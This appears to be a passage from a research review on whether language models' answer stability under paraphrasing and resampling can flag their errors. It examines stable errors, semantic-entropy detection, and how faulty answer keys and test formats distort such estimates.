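| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 27.0% | 64.5% |

On a second measure, the average size of the change between versions, the larger Hermes model did worse than the smaller one, while the larger gpt-oss model still did better. For both measures, the researchers turned each written solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar it was to a reference solution. A response counted as stable if this similarity changed by less than 0.05. Neither measure tests whether the final answer stayed the same, so two solutions with different answers can count as stable if they use similar language, and two with the same answer can count as unstable if one explains more.

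The test was also small and noisy. Each model answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed even without rewording. With 19 problems and eight versions, the two Qwen3 models differ by about 15 comparisons out of 152. The version that hurt every model added a contrasting scenario, which the researchers accept does not strictly preserve the meaning. The results are too weak to establish a general decline with size.

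In a larger study, *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. They concluded that sensitivity to phrasing "does not fade as models get better". On GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b scored 94.8 per cent with the original wordings, but only 38.0 per cent when it had to answer every wording of a problem correctly to get credit. They argue that the best models' scores depend most on the wording because these models lose far more correct answers to rewording than they gain.

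This follows largely from how they count gains and losses. A model that gets 95 per cent of problems right can lose up to 95 points and gain no more than 5, so its losses will outweigh its gains even if its answers are more stable than a weak model's. A fairer comparison is the share of a model's right answers that survive every rewording, which can be calculated from their figures. On GSM8K it is about 40 per cent for the two strongest models and between 3 and 9 per cent for the three weakest. On MATH-Hard, a set of difficult problems, it is 26 per cent for the two strongest and zero for the two weakest. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the pattern is much weaker, with every model between 12 and 30 per cent.

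A survival rate of 40 per cent is still low for problems that these models nearly always solve. Faghih and colleagues used fewer and milder paraphrases, and found that gpt-oss-20b solved at least 67 per cent of GSM8K problems in every wording. Some of the rewordings by Thakur and colleagues put the problem into a profession's language, rewrote it as computer code or split it into a series of smaller questions. Splitting the problem made 49 per cent of previously right answers wrong, and adding white space made 12 per cent wrong. Language models checked that each rewording kept the original answer, but no human did. The testing itself may also have been faulty, because Qwen3-8B scored 48 per cent on the original GSM8K problems in Thakur's study and 93 per cent in Faghih's, a gap too large for the choice of problems to explain.

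Better evidence that stability does not simply rise with model size comes from tasks other than answering questions. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, larger reward models in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families tended to be more sensitive to paraphrased instructions than smaller ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) examined AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Robustness generally improved with model size, but consistency, which the paper measures separately, often got worse. Sensitivity to paraphrased instructions still varied widely between models.

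### Tasks where stability is close to its ceiling

Models are almost completely stable on some tasks they have almost mastered. With long reasoning, the Qwen 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters gave their most common result in at least 99 per cent of wordings on MATH-500, and got 99 or 100 per cent of the original problems right. Stability on IMDB was nearly as high under a stricter test, with up to 94 per cent of answers staying the same across all 24 versions. On GSM8K, the strongest models give their most common result in about 95 per cent of wordings, and flaws in the paraphrases explain some of the remaining variation.

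Stronger models do not answer more stably on facts they have only partly learned, as results on SimpleQA show, or in some specialist work. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four vision-language systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8 to 23 per cent of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, so roughly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

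The large studies above tested only models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models have mastered many more tasks. If stability still rises with performance, it should now be near its ceiling on those tasks too, but there is little evidence for this. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each gave the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of ten paraphrased pairs of moral dilemmas. With so few pairs, each rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found that the two models' responses to 15 questions about bird flu stayed close in meaning over 30 repeats and five reformulations. Neither study marked answers as right or wrong.

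*AlienBench* (2026), which covers models released since mid-2026, asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored how unusual the result was. Depending on the wording, the average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 3.8 to 6.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The wordings differ slightly in meaning (one states that the creature "evolved"), and varied answers are not a flaw in a task without a right answer. But the result shows that wording still affects how even very capable models answer open-ended questions.

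Instability cannot flag every error if errors outnumber unstable answers. On the tasks that models have nearly mastered, errors do not yet outnumber unstable answers. GPT-4.1 gets 6 per cent of GSM8K wrong and has conflicting grades on 15 per cent. On MATH-500, it gets 6 per cent wrong and has conflicting grades on 8 per cent. On IMDB, models are wrong on 3 to 5 per cent of reviews and unstable on 6 to 19 per cent.

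The limit applies instead to SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1's answers are least stable. The model gets half of the questions wrong and receives conflicting grades on 30 per cent, so changes in grade could flag at most about three fifths of its errors. Comparing the answers themselves might raise that limit, because it would also catch questions where the model gives a different wrong answer each time.

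## Are the errors that remain in strong models stable ones?

To find out whether a strong model's few errors are stable, researchers have to mark its answers and examine the wrong ones separately.

Even on simple tasks, strong models can make the same mistake repeatedly. In another of Riasat's gene-selection tests, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to list the genes whose adjusted p-value, a measure of statistical significance, lay between 0.05 and 0.10. There were 35 such genes, and a spreadsheet filter could find them. Riasat ran the same prompt ten times with the temperature at zero, which left the models little room to vary. Their answers barely changed, yet their overlap with the correct list was only 0.47 out of 1 for GPT-5.2, 0.28 for Gemini 3 and 0 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini may have listed all 127 genes with values up to 0.15, since 35 divided by 127 is 0.28. The test shows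 that stable errors occur in strong models, but not how common they are.

### Error counts from small to large models

Tan and colleagues made the clearest comparison across model sizes. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama models, from 1 billion to 70 billion. The models answered science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. An error counted as stable only if all 16 responses to the question, 15 of them random samples, had the same meaning.

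Compared with smaller models, larger models made fewer unstable errors but about as many stable ones, or more. Stable errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors, so s0 rose with model size, as in the invented example. Tan and colleagues present the counts in charts without exact figures, so it is uncertain how fast s0 rose.

The counts also don't show where a large model's stable errors come from. The large model may repeat the same false answers as the small model, or it may consistently give one of several wrong answers that the small model alternated between. In the second case, making the model larger makes an error that a supervisor could have caught look reliable.

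Requiring all 16 responses to match is a strict test. If a model gives its most common wrong answer 95 per cent of the time, a further 15 samples would all match that answer only 46 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, they would all match 86 per cent of the time. A small increase in how often a model repeats its most common wrong answer could nearly double the count of stable errors, although a supervisor who drew only three or four samples would hardly notice the difference.

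The share of errors that are stable also depends on the sampling temperature. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, resampled 1,000 wrong answers to which two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, had assigned a probability of at least 95 per cent. The share of errors that persisted was 94 to 96 per cent at a temperature of 0.2, 68 to 72 per cent at 0.7, and 44 to 50 per cent at 1.0. Studies that use different temperatures can therefore report very different shares of stable errors for the same model.

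### Why semantic entropy misses stable errors

Tan and colleagues also tested whether automatic detectors could find each kind of error. One detector was semantic entropy. In its simplest form, it groups the samples by meaning, finds the share *p* of samples in each group, and sums −*p* log *p* over the groups. The score is 0 if all 15 samples mean the same thing, 0.64 if ten have one meaning and five another, and 2.71 if all 15 differ in meaning. A higher score is supposed to mean that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

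The researchers built test sets that each contained right answers and only one kind of error, either stable or unstable. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.92 on the sets with unstable errors, depending on the model and the questions, but about 0.36 to 0.54 on the sets with stable errors, which is close to guessing or worse. The other three detectors they tested, not all of which rely on agreement between answers, also had trouble with stable errors.

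For semantic entropy, the poor result follows almost entirely from the definition of a stable error. The samples all agree, so the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. In the AUROC calculation, a right answer whose samples also all agree ties with the error and counts as half, while a right answer with any variation counts as zero. AUROC is therefore half the share of right answers that are unanimous, so it cannot exceed 0.5. If 92 per cent of them are unanimous, it is 0.46. A few results are slightly above 0.5, so the scores did not all tie exactly, probably because some versions of semantic entropy also use the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

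The good result on unstable errors has a similar explanation. The researchers had selected errors whose samples disagreed, and semantic entropy measures disagreement.

A supervisor faces both stable and unstable errors. If the right answers are the same in both tests, the AUROC for the mixture is the average of the two results, weighted by how common each kind of error is. Althoubi quotes one pair of Tan's results, 0.88 for unstable errors and 0.46 for stable ones. With those figures, AUROC would be 0.82 for the weaker model in the invented example (s0 of 0.14) and 0.58 for the stronger one (s0 of 0.71). Tan and colleagues did not observe such a fall directly, because they ran the detectors only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their evidence of a trend with size comes from the error counts.

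### Errors that rewording could expose

Rewording might change some of the errors that Tan's resampling counted as stable. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a model can be certain of a wrong answer in one prompt and answer correctly in another. They chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then added text before them, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then got some of the questions wrong.

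Between 10 and 40 per cent of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether the researchers measured certainty by the answer's probability or by semantic entropy. Someone who resampled only the longer prompt could easily have trusted these answers, but comparing them with the answers to the plain question would have exposed the errors.

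Some of the high-certainty errors persisted under a different introduction, about two students taking a test. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the two sets of errors overlapped by 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent expected by chance. Because Simhi and colleagues deliberately looked for questions on which the extra text changed the answer, their results cannot show what share of Tan's stable errors would persist after rewording.

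### Other comparisons by size

*The Hot Mess of AI* found that whether errors become more stable as models grow depends on the difficulty of the question. The researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions, sampling at least 30 answers to each question with varied worked examples in the prompt. They estimated difficulty from the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models performed better at every difficulty level. On easy questions, the share of error due to variation between answers fell with size, so the remaining error was more systematic, much as Tan's counts would suggest. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

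This share is not the same as s0, but the result suggests that errors may become more stable on material a model has nearly mastered but not on material at the limit of its ability. Tan's short factual questions are not enough to settle this, because few of them require long reasoning.

Two other studies compare only two model sizes each. Simhi and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-2 27B gave wrong answers with about the same certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B gave more wrong answers with at least 95 per cent confidence than Qwen3-8B, even though the larger model was more accurate. The counts differ between their tables (2,061 against 1,768 in one and 1,130 against 924 in another), but the increase is similar, at 17 and 22 per cent. Neither comparison measures how often the larger model repeats an error. Only Tan and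 colleagues show stable errors holding level or rising across a wide range of sizes, and the models they tested date from 2024.

### Recent models on finance questions

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed counts for more recent models. They tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions from the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) Level 1, CFA Level 2, and Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exams. The fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables.

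The researchers varied each question in up to ten ways, with three versions of each variation. These included paraphrasing, reordering the options, adding irrelevant text, and translating the question into Spanish, French or German. Another variation, negation, reversed the question and changed the right answer, so the test measures more than stability under equivalent wordings. Language models wrote the variations, and other models checked them.

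For each question and type of variation, a consistency score compared the answer to the original question with the answers to the three new versions. Zhang and colleagues counted scores of 0.8 or more as highly consistent, which produced these figures for their 23,170 observations:

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
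| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

An unstable answer is nearly six times as likely to be wrong as a stable one, and accepting only the stable answers lowers the error rate by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent. Yet 60 per cent of the errors are stable, which is why the AUROC calculated earlier from these counts was only 0.66.

About 10 per cent of the answers are unstable and 9 per cent are wrong, so the unstable answers could have included every error. But two thirds of the unstable answers are right, so the filter flags only 40 per cent of the errors.

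The 23,170 observations are not independent. Each of the 800 questions supplies an average of about 29, across different variations, models and test set-ups. If a model always gets a question wrong, that question adds many stable errors to the table. The 2,014 errors therefore come from far fewer questions, and the estimate of s0 is less precise than the size of the table suggests.

### Thresholds and identical answers

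Zhang and colleagues argue that their result does not depend on the threshold, because the share of all observations that are both highly consistent and wrong falls only from 7.2 to 5.05 per cent as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1. Much of this steadiness comes from the scoring. Four answers to a multiple-choice question score 1 if all four match and 0.59 if three match, with no possible score in between. A threshold of 0.8 therefore already requires all four to match, and raising it further has no effect on these questions.

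The researchers also report that 77.7 per cent of the highly consistent errors were "complete answer collapse", in which the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. This figure probably reflects the format of the questions. There were 942 identical errors, the same as the number of highly consistent errors on the three multiple-choice sets, and the other 271 match the number on FinQA. Most likely, every highly consistent error on a multiple-choice question counted as identical, as the threshold requires, and none on FinQA did, perhaps because a model can write the same number in several ways.

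For paraphrases alone, highly consistent errors made up 6.4 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's observations and 5.3 per cent of GPT 5.5's. In 113 of these 165 errors (68.5 per cent), the model gave the same wrong answer each time. If the explanation above is right, 68.5 per cent is the share of these errors that came from multiple-choice questions, and it would not mean that the model wavered on the rest.

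Zhang and colleagues do not report how many errors were unstable under paraphrase, so s0 for paraphrasing cannot be calculated from their figures. A rough comparison is possible with repeated prompting, in which they asked the same question with different instructions for reasoning. Repeated prompting produced highly consistent errors in 5.0 per cent of Claude's observations and 4.9 per cent of GPT's, slightly less often than paraphrasing did, so there is no sign here that paraphrasing left fewer stable errors.

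### Differences between the finance exams

The share of errors that were stable varied a good deal between the four sets:

| Question set | Errors | Stable errors | s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 0.48 |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 0.58 |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 0.60 |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 0.83 |

The models were wrong about 8 or 9 per cent of the time on every set, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the range in s0. CFA Level 2 requires more calculation steps than Level 1, and its errors were more often stable. More than four fifths of the errors on FinQA were stable, even though four independent miscalculations would rarely produce the same number. A wrong entry in the answer key could also make a stable correct answer look like a stable error.

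Chance matches are more likely on multiple-choice questions but would still be rare. Four independent guesses among three options would all agree about 4 per cent of the time, far below the 48 per cent on CFA Level 1. Many errors in these recent models are therefore stable, even if the exact share is uncertain. The two models also shared more of these errors than expected by chance, which limits what a comparison between them could detect.

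### Repeated errors on mortgage documents

In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that recur when the evidence changes. They gave seven models the kind of questions that mortgage lenders ask about an applicant's finances, such as which deposits count as large. For each question and intended type of answer, they generated two sets of documents and measured how often a model that was wrong on one set was also wrong on the other. Because the documents change and the question stays the same, this does not test paraphrase stability.

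| Model | Error rate | Wrong on second set after error on first | Wrong on second set after success on first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.5% | 84.8% | 17.6% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.5% | 73.5% | 17.3% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 |
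| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 |

Depending on the model, an error on the first set made an error on the second 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely. Toles and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation. A review of 36 of Gemini's errors supports this in some cases. For example, Gemini treated all wire transfers as international, which would cause mistakes in many sets of documents. But a model can also get a difficult question wrong twice for unrelated reasons. The ratio shows only that errors cluster on certain questions, which is weaker evidence of false beliefs than a model repeating the same wrong answer.

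The ratio tends to be higher for the more accurate models because they rarely fail on the second set of documents after succeeding on the first. A smaller share of their errors recur. The three most accurate models repeat 61 to 76 per cent of their errors on the second set, and the three least accurate repeat about 85 per cent. Some of this difference is due to chance, since a model that is wrong two thirds of the time will often be wrong twice. The models also come from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it does not support the idea that a growing share of errors recur as models become more accurate.

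## Could faulty answer keys and test formats make the signal look worse than it is?

Every estimate of s0 depends on an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. If the key is wrong on a question and a model answers it correctly in every wording, the study records a stable error. This matters more as models improve, because their real errors become rarer while the number of mistakes in the key stays the same.

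### A model with no stable errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong. All 20 wrong answers are unstable and 98 per cent of the 980 right answers are stable, so the true s0 is 0 and the true AUROC is 0.99. Now suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 questions that the model answers correctly and stably. The study would record 50 errors, 30 of them stable, giving an s0 of 0.60 and an AUROC of 0.69. A supervisor who accepted only the stable answers would accept no wrong ones, but the study would report an error rate of about 3 per cent among those answers.

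The table shows models of different ability graded against the same 30 wrong answer keys. None of them makes a stable error, and the true AUROC is 0.99 in every row.

| True error rate | Recorded error rate | Measured s0 | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 13% | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Anyone comparing these models would conclude that errors become more stable as models improve. In practice, the weaker models would also answer some of the wrongly keyed questions incorrectly, which would make the false trend steeper.

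Wrong answer keys do much less harm when real errors are common. For a test where half the answers are right, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) approximates the expected change in AUROC from random marking mistakes as the share of wrong marks times |2 × AUROC − 1|. With 3 per cent of marks wrong, an AUROC of 0.99 would fall only to 0.96. In the worked example it falls by ten times as much, because the false errors outnumber the real ones.

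A 3 per cent fault rate is realistic. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites earlier estimates that at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong on average across ten common machine-learning test sets, and that 6.5 per cent of MMLU questions contain errors.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show that marking mistakes can also make an uncertainty score look better or worse than it is if the mistakes are correlated with the score. Uncorrelated mistakes at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5. The researchers compared seven marking methods and found that several depended on answer length, as did several of the uncertainty scores, so changing the marking method changed which score came out best. Language-model judges were among the methods that agreed best with human markers.

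### Physics answers that experts marked again

The most detailed evidence about false errors comes from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review six benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists examined every question where the benchmark had marked the answers of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, as wrong, and decided whether the fault lay with the question or its answer key, the automatic grader, or the model.

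| Benchmark | Rejected | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 (57%) | 95 (38%) | 12 (5%) |

In one grader error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but PHYBench's rule-based grader gave the answer no credit. Such a grader would make a model look stably wrong if it always wrote its correct answer in an unexpected form. In one faulty question, a flight time for an electron was marked as correct in the key, although the question gave no distance or speed.

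On the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. Adding those results gives 308 faults, of which 63 per cent lay with the benchmark, 31 per cent with the grader and 6 per cent with the model. The 250 rejected questions are a better guide to recorded errors, because the 308 faults come from two kinds of review.

The audit of HLE-Physics and PHYBench comes closest to a test of stable errors, because it included only questions the model failed on every one of up to five attempts. Reviewers attributed 11 of these 154 repeated failures, or 7 per cent, to the model. The study does not show whether the five answers to a question matched, so some of the failures may have been unstable.

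The reviewers often disagreed, but mostly about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and gave different verdicts on 56. Only 22 of those disagreements were about whether the model was at fault. Even if all 22 were model errors, on top of the 12 already counted, the model would be responsible for at most 14 per cent of the rejections. However, the reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them.

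A fault in the question also doesn't make the model's answer right. If a question leaves out a necessary assumption, it may have no clearly correct answer. Such a question should be left out of the calculation of s0 rather than counted as answered correctly.

After Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions and changed the grading, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. The new score is probably a little too high, because the reviewers checked only rejected answers on this benchmark and so could not find questions where a wrong answer matched a wrong key.

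Some repeated errors remained after the corrections. Across all six benchmarks, the model gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of 462 questions. One of these questions asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are numbers used in quantum field theory calculations. In all four attempts the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves, so a faulty answer key did not cause the error.

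### Keys that stronger models correct

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Chandra and colleagues do not say how many solutions were corrected, but Astra's final score with web access was 49 out of 50, so most of the errors they first recorded must have come from the answer key. They ran each agent only once per setting, so the test cannot measure stability, but it shows that even specialists' answer keys can be less reliable than the model under test.

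In medicine, wrong answer keys appear to explain a smaller share of the failures. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 3,076 exam and research questions, and all twelve failed 107 of them. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys and found problems with 65 of the 107, but with none of 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. It judged only 18 of the keys plainly wrong. Most of the other questions it faulted were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer.

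The best model failed about 360 questions, so those 65 would account for about 18 per cent of its errors, though the audit did not cover all of the others. No clinician checked the verdicts, and an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models it checks. The study measures agreement between models, not one model's stability under rewording.

Agreement among strong models is a poor test of whether a key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of models' answers to find suspect questions, and flagged 6 of 165 from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA whose keys experts had validated. On these questions, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. The question writers had designed the wrong options to be tempting, so the stronger models may well be making the same mistake. But some GPQA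 keys do look wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes one question that every model answered D, although the listed answer is B.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions from wrong keys. Ambiguous questions can also create false stable errors if a model always chooses the same reasonable interpretation and is marked wrong because the key does not allow it.

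### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice test, a model may keep choosing C partly because of where the option appears. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, with correct answers split equally among A, B, C and D. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. Ding then compared the most common answers by content, not letter.

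| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same content in all three orders | 35% | 56% |
| Accuracy in the original order | 50% | 46% |
| Accuracy after shuffling | 29% | 39% |

Both models also avoided D, choosing it about 15 or 16 per cent of the time, whichever answer was placed there, so agreement on a letter partly reflects its position. With only 48 questions, the shares in the first row are uncertain by about 14 percentage points, and the ranges for accuracy before and after shuffling overlap.

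If a model repeats a wrong letter because of its position, shuffling the options would change some wrong answers that had looked stable, which would lower s0. It would also lower s1, because the fall in accuracy suggests that some right answers depend on position too. Ding does not report content stability separately for right and wrong answers, so shuffling could raise or lower AUROC.

This uncertainty affects several earlier results. Lunardi and colleagues never changed the order of the answer options, so their stability rates may be too high. Zhang and colleagues tested reordering separately from paraphrasing, so their paraphrasing scores do not control for option position. But their highest share of stable errors was on FinQA, which has no answer options to reorder.

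Listing the answer options may encourage repeated mistakes even when their order changes, because the same tempting wrong answer appears every time. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from their medical questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. They did not test rewordings of the open-ended questions, so their results don't show whether the models would repeat the same wrong answers without seeing them listed.

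### Paraphrases that change the right answer

Faulty paraphrases have the opposite effect on the count of stable errors. *FormInv* tests models on true mathematical statements and rewordings of them. In one theorem, if a number divides both m and n, it divides their sum. In one rewording, a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. A model that judges both statements correctly will accept the first and reject the second, but a stability test would count this as a change of answer.

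The 47 per cent fault rate mentioned earlier reflects errors like this one in an audit of only 15 rewordings of logical connectives. Faults in other types of paraphrase seem rarer. The same audit flagged 4 of 129 paraphrases in MathCheck, a published benchmark. Removing them moved GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from second to fourth of the four models compared.

The automatic audit flags a paraphrase when most models answer the original question correctly but the paraphrase incorrectly. It therefore misses faulty paraphrases when the models guess the intended meaning. A manual check of 40 MathCheck paraphrases found four problems that the audit had missed. The audit could also flag a sound paraphrase because the models all make the same mistake on it, so human reviewers still need to check what it flags.

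Suppose s1 is 0.98, s0 is 0.60 and one question in ten has a paraphrase that alters its meaning and makes the model change an otherwise stable answer. Measured s1 falls to 0.88 and s0 to 0.54. The study would undercount stable errors, but AUROC would also fall slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67, because right answers lose more stability than wrong ones. If the model responded to the altered meaning only when its original answer was right, AUROC would fall to 0.64.

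Removing the flagged paraphrases still leaves some right answers unstable. Every model accepted 43 of the theorems in their original wording. At least one paraphrase that passed the audit made DeepSeek V3 change its answer on 4.7 per cent of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41.9 per cent.

### How much of the evidence could be an artefact?

Wrong answer keys could explain a substantial part of the stable errors found so far. Zhang and colleagues recorded stable errors in 5.2 per cent of their observations. If the key was wrong in 3 per cent of observations, and the model was stably right in all of them, s0 would fall from 0.60 to 0.39 and AUROC would rise from 0.66 to 0.77. If the key was wrong in 5.2 per cent, that could account for every stable error. The overlap between the two models' errors is not evidence against this, because a wrong key would mark both models as wrong whenever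 both answered correctly.

The same objection applies to the trend Tan and colleagues found across model sizes. Larger models would know the true answer to more of the wrongly keyed questions, and marking those answers wrong could keep the count of stable errors level even if real ones were becoming rarer. Without re-marking, their counts cannot establish that real stable errors persist as models grow.

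But wrong answer keys don't explain the gene lists in Riasat's test or Gemini's false claim about wire transfers. These cases and the symmetry-factor mistake show that strong models do make stable errors. It is still unclear how common such errors are and whether their share rises as models improve.

A clean study would have experts re-mark every stable error without telling them which answer came from the model and which from the key. They would also re-mark a random sample of stable answers marked right under the key, since correcting only the recorded errors would favour the model. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers would shuffle the options in every rewording and compare the content of the answers. Human reviewers would check that each paraphrase keeps the same correct answer. The study would report s0 and AUROC before and after the corrections.

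Experts could check the answer keys for Zhang's stable errors, which number at most 800 because they all come from a pool of 800 questions. Another option is to use a computer program to generate both the questions and their correct answers, though this works only for subjects where a program can calculate the answers.

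## Does discrimination rise or fall from weaker to stronger models?

Researchers have found changes in both directions. On three benchmarks, paraphrase stability separates right from wrong answers better for larger Llama models than for smaller ones. But resampling agreement gets worse at separating them on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, and on graduate-level science questions it works less well for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

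Most of the direct comparisons come from four studies. Wu and colleagues tested paraphrasing, resampling and a third signal, cross-contextual consistency (C3), which measures how far a model's answers shift when a neutral sentence on the same topic precedes the question. The other three studies, by Ding, by Althoubi, and by Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, 2026), used only resampling. Ding reports rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when agreement is unrelated to correctness.

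| Study | Signal | Weaker and stronger model | Task | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Paraphrase | Llama 1B, 405B | CommonsenseQA | AUROC | Rises, 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Wu and colleagues | Paraphrase | Llama 1B, 405B | School statistics | AUROC | Rises, 0.52 to 0.76 |
| Wu and colleagues | C3 | Llama 1B, 405B | CommonsenseQA | AUROC | Rises, 0.68 to 0.79 |
| Wu and colleagues | Resampling | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | AUROC | Falls, 0.90 to 0.76 |
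| Ding | Resampling | GPT-4.1 nano, mini | GPQA | Rank correlation | Rises, 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Ding | Resampling | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | GPQA | Rank correlation | Falls, 0.35 to 0.20 |
| Ding | Resampling | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | GPQA | Rank correlation | Falls, 0.74 to 0.44 |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | Resampling | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU-Redux | AUROC of a stable/unstable flag | Falls, 0.72 to 0.54 |
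| Althoubi | Resampling | Qwen3 8B, 32B | GPQA | AUROC | Rises, 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Althoubi | Resampling | Qwen3 32B without and with reasoning | MATH-500 | AUROC | Falls, 0.96 to 0.94 |

### Paraphrase stability by model size

The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' results for each of their 16 models. The table orders their paraphrase AUROCs by model size within each family. The statistics questions come from MMLU. FActScore tests a model by having it write short biographies and checking each claim against Wikipedia.

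| Family, smallest to largest | School statistics | CommonsenseQA | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | 0.52, 0.48, 0.48, 0.54, 0.76 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 | 0.68, 0.70, 0.73, 0.85, 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.60, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.51, 0.57, 0.55 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 0.52, 0.51, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.57, 0.64 | 0.82, 0.95, 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash | 0.45, 0.46 | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.84 |
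| Mistral Small, Medium, Large | 0.52, 0.60, 0.42 | 0.63, 0.52, 0.62 | – |

In the Llama family, AUROC is higher for the largest model than for the smallest on all three benchmarks, and on two of them it rises with each increase in model size. The pattern is less consistent in the other families. When the smallest and largest models in each family are compared, AUROC rises in ten comparisons and falls in four, but two of the rises are only about 0.01.

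On these tasks, paraphrase stability usually separates right from wrong answers better in larger models. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran them at a temperature of 1, so answers could change because of random sampling as well as wording. They also counted a question as answered correctly if at least half of the model's samples were right, which itself creates some link between agreement and correctness.

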